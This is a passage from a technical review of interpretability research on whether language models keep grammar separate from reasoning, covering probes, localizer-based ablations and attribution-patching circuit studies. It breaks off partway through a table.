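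The study covered English, Chinese and German, with 8,000 to 67,000 grammar pairs per language and 49,340 conceptual pairs in each. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, each in a basic version and a version trained for chat. To guard against probes that exploit quirks of the data, He and colleagues trained the same probe on a random vector for each sentence and adjusted the score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = P \left(1 + \frac{0.5 - R}{0.5}\right),$$

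where $P$ is the score on the model's states and $R$ the score on the random vectors. If $R$ is at chance (0.5), the score does not change. If the random vectors give a perfect score, it falls to zero.

Grammar was easier to decode than conceptual knowledge in all six models and all three languages. The average syntax score was about 97% even at the last layer. When He and colleagues instead prompted the models to choose the better sentence, the syntax score was only 56.1%, so the internal states contained information that was often missing from the models' answers.

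He and colleagues also found that grammar generally became decodable in earlier layers than concepts did, measured by the first layer at which a probe reached 95% of its best score. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, found that probes on the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL came close to their best score after about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for word forms, and 20 for constructions in which grammar interacts with meaning.

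This is fairly weak evidence of some separation by stage, because grammar remains decodable in later layers, where conceptual knowledge becomes decodable too. The comparison may also favour grammar. Each English grammar task repeats a particular construction, whereas the conceptual pairs draw on 3,592 different properties, which makes them harder to classify with a single flat boundary.

Minimal pairs do not remove every shortcut either. *Decoding Probing* also tested GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these lists over a sentence discards word order, yet probes on the averages scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 English grammar tasks. In these tasks, the choice of words must largely reveal the answer. The adjustment for random vectors cannot correct for this, because random vectors contain no information about words.

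In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, in which the probe had to recognise errors unlike those in its training data. They trained it on 50,000 ordinary English sentences and a corrupted copy of each, made by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had designed to illustrate specific rules of grammar. Across six models, the probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probability that the model assigned to each sentence. When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, the probe was worse than the probability at telling them apart.

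The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, it scored a grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own probabilities. In Chinese, the figures were 67% and 58%. Cues specific to one dataset are unlikely to carry over to other languages, so the result is good evidence that models have a direction for grammaticality that is at least partly distinct from plausibility, though it is not evidence of separation by component. Even probes that read only about ten randomly chosen units had some success, which suggests that many units carry information about grammar.

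The direction probably captures only part of what models represent about grammar. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) subtracted the state for the ungrammatical sentence in each pair from the state for the grammatical one, so that the shared topic and meaning would mostly cancel out. Across 104 models, these differences were similar for pairs that tested the same specific rule, but much less similar for pairs that shared only a broad category, such as syntax.

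### Reasoning when the wording is controlled

To study reasoning in the same way, researchers need problems in which the logic varies independently of the words. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 syllogisms from the same small vocabulary for *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. Both the valid and the invalid syllogisms included some with true conclusions and some with false ones. For instance, "Some dogs are canines" is true, but it does not follow from "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats".

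When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, it recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. When it wrote out its reasoning, the 61% rose to 93%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of this bias in the models' internal states. They found a direction for validity by subtracting the average state before the answer "invalid" from the average state before "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using a task in which the models judged single statements true or false. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity between the two directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models they examined most closely. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's state could change its judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction could change its judgments of plausibility.

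Both directions come from the moment just before the model answers, so they might partly reflect a general tendency to approve or reject. Two other classification tasks produced directions with little similarity to the validity direction, which makes this less likely. But neither task involved judging whether something was correct, so the two directions could still share a general representation of "correct". Either way, these models do not cleanly separate logic from world knowledge. The experiment did not vary grammar, so it provides little evidence about whether they separate logic from grammar.

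*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, then swaps the two, so that both questions use the same words. Probes could still read the causal direction from the models' internal states, which would be impossible if they only detected which words were present. The models' yes-or-no answers, however, failed to express that direction.

Misleading wording provides another test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify three aspects of the capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier based only on which words the request contained. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the scores fell to 60% and 39%. The model's states therefore contained more than a record of the words, but the probe still depended heavily on familiar wording, which ordinary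 requests alone would not have revealed.

### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that a state contains information about a property, or about something correlated with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A failed probe shows less, because the state may contain the information in a more complicated form. Neither result shows what the model does with the information.

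*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's internal state can contain the correct value even when the model gives the wrong one. In one condition, the study looked at trials where the model had to choose among competing values and chose wrongly. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 74% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Even when a model uses a property, a probe may read it from different patterns of activity than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It broke the probe's direction down into *features*, patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to pick out of the model's states. It then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings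 overlapped by about 12%. Disabling features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe that developers use to monitor a model can therefore be accurate without tracking what drives the model's behaviour.

Kisako and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their evidence. They write that if language and arithmetic are separate inside a model, it should be possible to find an intervention that harms fluency but leaves reasoning intact, or the reverse.

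## Ablating the units that respond most to language

To find an intervention that harms fluency and leaves reasoning intact, researchers need to know which parts of a model to disable. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed the localizer that brain researchers use to find the human language network. They used it to find the units in a model that respond most to language, then disabled those units and measured how much grammatical ability the model retained.

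### Finding the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their stimuli from neuroscience, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. For each stimulus, they recorded the model's state at the last token after every layer. In Llama 3 8B, the state has 4,096 numbers after each of the 32 layers, which makes 131,072 units.

They then ran a t-test on every unit. If $\bar{u}_S$ and $\bar{u}_N$ are a unit's average values for sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances, the test statistic is

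$$t = \frac{\bar{u}_S - \bar{u}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}.$$

A unit's $t$ is large when its value is reliably higher for sentences. The researchers ranked all the units by $t$ and took the top 1% as the model's language units (1,310 units in Llama 3 8B). They also tried smaller sets, down to 0.125%.

Finally, they set these units to zero and tested the model. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, and repeated this with three different draws. Zeroing is a fairly blunt intervention because every layer adds to the state, so zeroing a unit after a given layer also erases what all the earlier layers added to it.

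### The effect on grammar

The study tested ten models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar. BLiMP measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%. GLUE is broader and includes tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The scores below are averages over the ten models.

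| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| Top 0.125% for language | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| Top 1% for language | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Random 1% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

The damage was also obvious in the models' writing. Every intact model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and most still did after losing a random 1% of their units. Without its language units, Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and Llama 3.1 8B wrote "of An O of An O of".

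This is a more general breakdown than most aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak ungrammatically but usually make sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) produced speech closer to that of patients by disabling attention heads chosen with the help of a classifier of aphasic speech. This worked in 38 of 42 settings, compared with 25 when the researchers disabled individual weights. Some of the garbling may therefore come from how researchers damage a model. But the search only shows that there are heads whose loss produces aphasic speech, and those heads may do other things as well.

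AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the language units responded most to new sentences, less to scrambled words and grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words, much as the human language network does. The units responded less to equations and C++ code than to sentences. Randomly chosen units did not show this pattern. This is good evidence that the language units are selective, but only an ablation could show whether a model can read code without them.

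The comparison with brain data gave a more limited result. The researchers used the values of the language units to predict activity in people's language networks as they read sentences, then did the same with random units. The language units predicted brain activity better than the random units when the sets were very small, up to 0.0625% of a model's units in one dataset and 0.25% in the other. At 1%, the share whose removal caused the damage described above, the language units had no significant advantage in either dataset.

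### Why one direction is not enough

AlKhamissi and colleagues did not report how well the models reasoned after losing their language units. They tested mathematics and social reasoning only after ablating other units, chosen with localizers for those abilities. They state that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it cannot perform any task posed in words. The garbled output makes this plausible, but they did not measure it. They also did not report grammar scores after ablating the reasoning units. The experiment shows that grammar depends on the language units, but showing a dissociation also requires evidence that some other ability survives their removal.

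The GLUE results hint at a separation between form and reasoning. Accuracy fell much more for judgments of acceptability and sentiment than for two tasks that involve inference, and the researchers suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units. Alternatively, the models may have had little accuracy to lose, since five of the ten averaged under 51% on GLUE before ablation.

Showing a double dissociation requires measuring both grammar and reasoning after ablating the language units, and again after ablating the reasoning units. Results from ablating the reasoning units alone could mislead, because almost any damage might harm a long calculation before it harms grammar, since one wrong step spoils the answer but a sentence with one odd word is still mostly grammatical. As with patients, the reverse result, in which ablating the language units harms grammar but spares reasoning, would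 rule this explanation out.

Testing the ablation of only one language's units can be misleading. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated units selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but only five models showed the full double dissociation, in which ablating the English units also hurts English more than Chinese.

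Testing whether reasoning survives when language fails is harder than testing the reverse. S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, could infer rules from lists of numbers without reading a sentence. But a language model receives every problem as tokens, and most reasoning tests are written in prose. Bare equations would be a fairer test, especially since the language units respond weakly to them.

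Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of using a localizer. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Ablating the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.0% and on tasks in other domains by 3.0%.

### Zero, mean and swapped values

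How much researchers can learn from an ablation depends on what replaces the unit's value. For example, a unit might hold 52 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 48 when it is singular. When the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", the unit holds 52, and a researcher disables it in one of three ways.

| Method | New value | Change | What the rest of the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
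| Zero ablation | 0 | −52 | a value far outside the unit's normal range |
| Mean ablation | 50 | −2 | a typical value that favours neither verb |
| Swapped activation | 48 | −4 | the value for "The key to the cabinet" |

All three methods remove the information that the subject is plural. But zero ablation also causes the kind of unnatural shift that Hanna and colleagues warn about, and that shift alone could make the model fail.

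Mean ablation disrupts the model less than zero ablation, but the average can also be an unnatural value. A unit that is +5 half the time and −5 the other half averages 0, a value it never takes. Swapping in the unit's activation from another real input avoids the unnatural values that both methods can produce.

But swapping activations disrupts only the information on which the two inputs differ. If a researcher takes the language neurons' values from "86 + 16" and puts them into a run on "86 + 15", any neuron that responds to addition problems in general will keep much the same value. The model can still parse the question, so its arithmetic might survive even if it relies on those neurons for parsing. Han and colleagues used swapped activations for their main results, but they report similar results with zero and mean ablation, which makes this explanation less likely.

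### The objection about outlier units

Hanna and colleagues criticize how the language-unit experiment selects units, as well as its use of zeros. In many models, a few *outlier* units have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. These models depend so heavily on outliers that storing their values less precisely can severely impair performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select outliers because their values are so large. Zeroing them would then severely impair the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

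The first part of this argument doesn't quite fit the test that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. If all of a unit's values were 20 times larger, the numerator and denominator of $t$ would both grow 20-fold and $t$ would stay the same, so large values alone cannot put a unit in the top 1%. But an outlier could still get there if its value differed reliably between sentences and non-words, and zeroing it would then do far more harm than its role in language could explain. Random units are a poor control for this because outliers are rare and most random draws would miss them.

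Some of the published scores seem to fit the objection. In Gemma 2B, zeroing just 46 language units cut the SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 163 language units made no difference. Gemma 2B was also the only model whose score fell sharply when random units were zeroed. Zeroing a random 0.5% of its units left the score unchanged, but zeroing 1% lowered it to 66%, averaged over three draws. Perhaps one of those draws included a unit that the model cannot do without.

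AlKhamissi and colleagues could have tested this with mean ablation or by comparing the language units with random units of similar size, but they report neither. The objection therefore still applies to their claim about what the units do. It is weaker against their finding that the units respond more to sentences than to equations or code, because that finding involved no ablation.

### Different grammatical rules, different units

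Sentences differ from strings of non-words in vocabulary, meaning and grammar at once. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a narrower contrast in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they looked for the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "The cats annoy Tim" from "The cats annoys Tim", in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights.

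The selection was consistent. When the researchers split the sentences for a phenomenon in half and searched each half separately, the two searches shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They also ran a control that bears on the outlier objection, in which they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and searched again. If the method favoured outliers regardless of the contrast, two such searches would find many of the same units. They shared 1.03%, about what two random selections would share.

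The ablations gave a weaker result. Zeroing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop ranged across models from 20.91% in Gemma 3 to 0.76% in DeepSeek. With 5% of units zeroed, accuracy fell by 15.17% for the phenomenon's units and 12.72% for random units, so most of the drop came from losing that many units of any kind.

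Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean ablation, and the gap narrowed to 7.88% for the chosen units against 5.82% for random ones. This is a weak check on zero ablation because they calculated the mean over all units in all layers. That mean was very close to zero in five of the seven models, so the two experiments were effectively the same in those models.

Their main finding concerns *agreement*, the requirement that one word match another in number or gender. Its types include agreement between a subject and its verb, a determiner and its noun ("these dishes"), and a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Units for one type of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for other types, but by only 6% to 8% with those for phenomena unrelated to agreement. Overlap within each type was higher still, at 69% for determiner–noun agreement. Agreement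 was also among the most coherent categories in Russian and Chinese.

They conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to grammar, but another of their controls makes this less certain. They replaced nouns or verbs so that a sentence changed in meaning but remained grammatical, and searched for units that responded to the change. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, more than the units for unrelated grammatical phenomena did. Some of the agreement units may simply respond to unexpected words. This weakens the case for a part of the model devoted to agreement, but it matters little for the division between formal and functional competence, since word meaning counts as formal.

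For rules other than agreement, the units varied greatly between rules. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared one was relevant to 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. Hanna and colleagues also found little overlap between the circuits for different grammatical tasks. So although one localizer can pick out a set of "language units", those units may do different things. The human language network, by contrast, seems to have no area for grammar alone.

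### Localizers for mathematics and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted the localizers for two other brain networks. To find units like those of the multiple demand network, they compared responses to 100 hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) and 100 easy ones (numbers up to 20). To find units for theory of mind, they compared responses to ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or record. They zeroed the top 1% of units from each contrast in ten models, then tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and ToMi, a set of stories in which someone moves an object.

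Only three models showed specialised units for mathematics, and only four showed them for social reasoning. The clearest case for mathematics was Phi-3.5 Mini. Ablating the chosen units lowered its MATH score from 40% to 32%, while ablating random units did not lower it. Llama 2 13B, another of the three, scored 29% on the four-option questions before ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The two models with the highest MATH scores, both versions of Qwen2.5, lost as much accuracy from ablating random units as from ablating the mathematics units.

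All of these models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledged that specialisation might appear only in larger ones. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested this with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, ranging from 3 to 90 billion weights. They used the same two localizers, zeroed the top 1% of units, and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units or the 1% with the lowest $t$ values.

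Ablating the top units did not harm performance significantly more than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more harm than ablating either the top or the random ones. Ablating the mathematics units harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did, which is the opposite of what a localizer for social reasoning should produce.

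The bottom units have a large negative $t$, which means their values are reliably lower for hard sums than for easy ones, so they could easily carry information about the sum. A unit that responds equally to both has a $t$ near zero. Jamaa and colleagues nevertheless describe the bottom units as the least involved in the task, which makes their importance on MATH seem bizarre. The damage from ablating them may only show that a localizer shouldn't be restricted to units whose values go up. It doesn't show that the top units are especially important, since ablating those did no more harm than ablating random ones.

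In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a better control and many more stimuli. They tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for *pragmatics* (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated (r = 0.68). This could reflect a shared mechanism, or just that better models do better at most things. The researchers therefore built about 1,400 stimuli, covering false beliefs, economic games, moral intent and communication, and used them to select up to 1% of the units in each of 20 models. As a control, they used an equal number of units with $t$ values closest to zero.

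Zeroing the theory-of-mind units harmed both abilities. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the loss was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics compared with the intact model, but only 0.06 and 0.07 compared with the control ablation. The differences from the control were statistically credible, but their small size implies that zeroing units that did not respond to the contrast would have done most of the same harm. Of the eight versions of the localizer, only those based on false beliefs and economic games selected units whose zeroing clearly did more harm than their controls.

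This study also measured language performance after ablating the social units, which AlKhamissi and colleagues had not reported. The models showed no credible loss on two language benchmarks, but the estimate was imprecise. The researchers had predicted that the ablation would harm pragmatics more than language, but the harm to pragmatics was not credibly greater. One of the two benchmarks is also partly a test of reasoning, because the models must judge whether one sentence follows from another.

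The units may not be specifically social either. Ablating them harmed *entity tracking*, such as remembering which object is in which box, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. Predicting where Ben will look for the keys requires knowing where the keys were, so a shared mechanism for tracking objects could explain much of the result.

### Why localizers work better for language

Localizer studies have shown that models contain units that respond selectively to sentences, and that zeroing these units severely damages grammar. They have not shown that reasoning survives this damage, and they have not reliably found units that matter more than others for reasoning, let alone units that matter for reasoning but not for language.

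One reason may be that the contrast for language is much stronger. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) trained a model so that neighbouring units would respond to similar things, then applied localizers for all three networks. They measured selectivity as the difference between a group of units' responses to the two conditions, relative to the spread of those responses. Selectivity was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.15 for theory of mind.

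The contrast between hard and easy sums also assumes that activity rises with effort, as it does in the brain's multiple demand network. This may not hold for models. A transformer puts every token through the same layers however hard the problem is, so there is no obvious reason for its mathematics units to have higher values when the sum is harder. Both kinds of sum need arithmetic, so subtracting the response to easy sums from the response to hard ones may largely cancel out the response to arithmetic, and what remains could be a response to larger numbers. The example sums that AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues give also include the answer, so a model could read them without calculating anything.

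The localizers may therefore have missed reasoning units that the models do have. Han and colleagues found neurons for formal reasoning without a localizer, even in Qwen2.5 72B, one of the models in which Jamaa and colleagues had tried the localizers.

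## Comparing the circuits behind grammar and reasoning tasks

Localizers select units by their responses, whether or not those units affect the model's answer. Researchers can also start from the answer and work back to the parts of the model that produced it. Hanna et al. and Han et al. both used this approach to compare grammar and reasoning, but Han et al. found a much sharper division between the two.

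### Attribution patching

Both studies use *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. The method requires a minimal pair of inputs with different correct answers. For subject–verb agreement, the original input might be "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and the alternative "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". The method also requires a measure $m$ of how strongly the model favors the correct answer, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

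The most direct way to test a neuron is to run the model on the original, swap in the neuron's value from the alternative, and see how far $m$ falls. But Qwen2.5 72B has 80 layers with 29,568 neurons each, so testing them one at a time would take about 2.4 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how the output depends on each number inside the model. The score of neuron $i$ is

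$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's value and the last term, the gradient, is the rate at which $m$ changes as that value rises.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by 1 raises $m$ by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so swapping in the value for "key" should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it has no influence on the verb or has the same value in both versions.

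The score is an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. If a model is almost certain of "are", slightly changing one neuron's value may barely affect $m$, even though replacing the value entirely would. Hanna and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Han and colleagues use the simpler version, but they also ablate the neurons it selects, so their conclusions don't depend on the estimate alone.

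### Building and testing a circuit

Each head or block receives the sum of what earlier parts have added to the state, so researchers can treat one part's contribution to each later part as a separate connection, or *edge*. Hanna and colleagues score an edge much as they would a neuron, by combining the change in the earlier part's output with the gradient at the later part's input. They build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, because a part that pushes towards the wrong answer still belongs to the mechanism.

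To test the circuit, they run the model on the original input but replace whatever passes along all the other edges with its value from the alternative input. Most of the model then behaves as if it had read the alternative, so the right answer can survive only if the circuit carries the information that decides it. If $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score when every edge carries alternative values, and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit carries original ones, then *circuit faithfulness* is

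$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up circuit for the plural of an invented word. The original input is "First, there was one trult. Now there are two", and the alternative starts with two trults and ends with one. The preference for "trults" over "trult" is 3.51 on the original and −2.41 on the alternative. With only the circuit's edges intact it is 3.29, so $F$ = (3.29 + 2.41) / (3.51 + 2.41) = 0.96, and the circuit recovers 96% of the model's performance. (This kind of faithfulness has nothing to do with whether a model's written reasoning is accurate.)

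For the real circuits, they looked for the smallest number of top-scoring edges that gave an $F$ of at least 0.85. Reaching an $F$ of 1 would mean adding many edges that each contribute very little. Raising the threshold to 0.90 led to the same conclusions. An ordinary ablation can show that a part is necessary for a task, while this test also checks that the selected parts are enough to perform it.

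### Grammar circuits share few connections

Hanna and colleagues built circuits for ten tasks in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. These were *base models*, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

| Task | Competence | Example | Answer | Share of model's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | formal | The keys on the cabinet | are | 0.71% |
| Gendered pronouns | formal | The heroine went home because | she | 0.40% |
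| Negative polarity | formal | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") | 2.24% |
| Word categories | formal | Roses are a type of | flower | 4.75% |
| Invented plurals | formal | There was one trult. Now there are two | trults | 2.08% |
| Indirect objects | functional | Mary and John went out. John gave some milk to | Mary | 3.24% |
| Entity tracking | functional | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the | apple | 4.54% |
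| Coloured objects | functional | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. The textbook is | orange | 3.00% |
| Comparing years | functional | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 or later | 1.05% |
| Capitals | functional | France, whose capital, | Paris | 0.99% |

They also ran the last task in reverse, asking for the country. Several of the functional tasks need little reasoning, but some models still did poorly on them. OLMo got only 42% of the entity-tracking problems right, so its circuit for that task underlies a fairly weak ability.

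The usual measure of overlap divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number found in either. Suppose one circuit has 1,000 edges, another has 4,000, and they share 600. Together they contain 1,000 + 4,000 − 600 = 4,400 different edges, so the overlap is 600 / 4,400 ≈ 0.14, even though the larger circuit contains 60% of the smaller one's edges. If it contained all of them, the overlap would still be only 0.25. Some of the real circuits differ in size even more. The circuit for gendered pronouns is on average about a twelfth the size of the one for word categories, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.08.

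The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. These figures are well above chance, because two random circuits each containing 2% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.01. They are also less low than they seem, since even circuits for rather similar tasks may overlap by only 0.3 to 0.4, according to Hanna and colleagues. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, had an overlap of 0.43. The three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation (indirect objects, entity tracking and coloured objects) averaged 0.27.

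Circuits for formal tasks therefore overlapped with each other about a third as much as circuits for two nearly identical tasks did, and only slightly more than they overlapped with circuits for functional tasks. In the brain's language network, the same areas respond to grammar and to word meanings. A model with a similar network should have shown much more overlap among formal tasks than between formal and functional ones.

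Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap did not separate the two competences either. Verb agreement, negative polarity and invented plurals formed a group, but the next task to join it was comparing years. The word-category task grouped with the tasks about situations, though its classification is doubtful because some researchers count knowing that a rose is a flower as world knowledge. Reclassifying it would not explain why comparing years grouped with grammar.

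Sentence parsing doesn't seem to be the main reason that functional circuits overlap with formal ones. If they overlapped only because the model has to parse the sentences in functional tasks, the functional circuits should contain the formal ones. They contained much of the small circuits for verb agreement and pronouns, but not those for word categories or negative polarity. Hanna and colleagues also rewrote the functional tasks for Llama 3 8B with as little language as possible, for example by turning the question about the war into "1842 < 18". The overlap with formal tasks was still low but above zero.

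Some of the overlap comes from the feed-forward blocks, all of which belong to every circuit. Nearly all the edges common to all the tasks connect two of these blocks. These edges span the whole depth of the model, so they are not simply an early stage that processes the input text. Excluding them lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Running one circuit on another's task

Overlap weights every shared edge equally, although some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, or how well the circuit for one task performs another. For instance, they kept only the verb-agreement circuit intact while the model did the pronoun task, and calculated $F$ as before.

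The median score was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional ones. The division was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole heads and blocks, or from single units in their outputs, instead of edges.

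This is evidence of a boundary between grammar and reasoning, but the scores are low. A circuit recovers at least 85% of performance on its own task, while the typical grammar circuit recovers only 11% on another grammar task. Grammar circuits seem to share something useful, but far less than a complete language system that would work for any grammar task.

Two circuits that share few edges can still have some success at each other's tasks if the shared edges are important. Hanna and colleagues suggest another explanation in the version published in March 2026. A model may have a pool of mechanisms for linguistic form, and a formal task may not need all of them. They add that more than one circuit from this pool might be able to solve some tasks. Low overlap between two circuits could then understate how many mechanisms are available for both tasks.

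Cross-task faithfulness has its own weaknesses. Larger circuits have some advantage, and those for word categories and coloured objects were among the best at other tasks. A circuit can also score well by leaving out parts that push towards the wrong answer. The three tasks about situations can all be solved by finding the right word earlier in the text and copying it. If their circuits succeed at each other's tasks because they share a way of copying words, we learn little about reasoning from their success.

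### Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues studied smaller parts of much larger models, scoring individual feed-forward neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, all trained to follow instructions. Their 46 tasks covered four domains. Eight tested language, mostly grammar. Twenty tested formal reasoning through arithmetic, logic and code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The researchers included a model on a task only if it answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs.

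For each task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the total number of different neurons in the two sets. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the sets within a model are equal in size, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two in different domains share about 6%. Even tasks in the same domain therefore use mostly different neurons. Tasks in different domains still share far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05%.

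The researchers then ablated the neurons for one task while the model performed another, replacing those neurons' values with values from the alternative version of the second task. They did this for all 2,070 combinations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
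|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate of the four domains. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the neurons for reasoning tasks lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The localizer studies did not establish this double dissociation. The case for a separate social domain is weaker, because the accuracy lost on social tasks when its neurons were ablated was not statistically different from the accuracy lost on other tasks.

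Han and colleagues also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. The result was 0.78. This is good evidence for the boundaries between the domains, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four, because they chose the number of groups in advance.

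Only language had many neurons in the early layers, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the model starts to parse the text there and then passes the result to its reasoning systems. A simpler explanation might be that language neurons appear earlier partly because of where the changed word stands. Han and colleagues calculated the scores only at the last position before the answer. In a task such as "This hat disgusts that", where the alternative ends in "those", the last word changes, so neurons at that position can respond to the difference from the first layer onwards. In "132 - 129 =", the number that changes comes earlier, and attention has to carry it to the last position before any neuron there can respond to it.

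### Why the two studies differ

The studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Two language tasks had an average overlap of 9.9% in the larger models, no higher than the median of 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. Neither study found one set of parts that all grammar tasks rely on. The results differ mainly in how much grammar shares with other tasks. The overlap between formal and functional tasks was 0.11 in the smaller models, whereas the overlap between language and the other domains was only 1.0% in the larger ones.

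The number of neurons selected could explain much of this gap. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with different cut-offs, measuring overlap in all six models and ablation losses in Qwen2.5 32B.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
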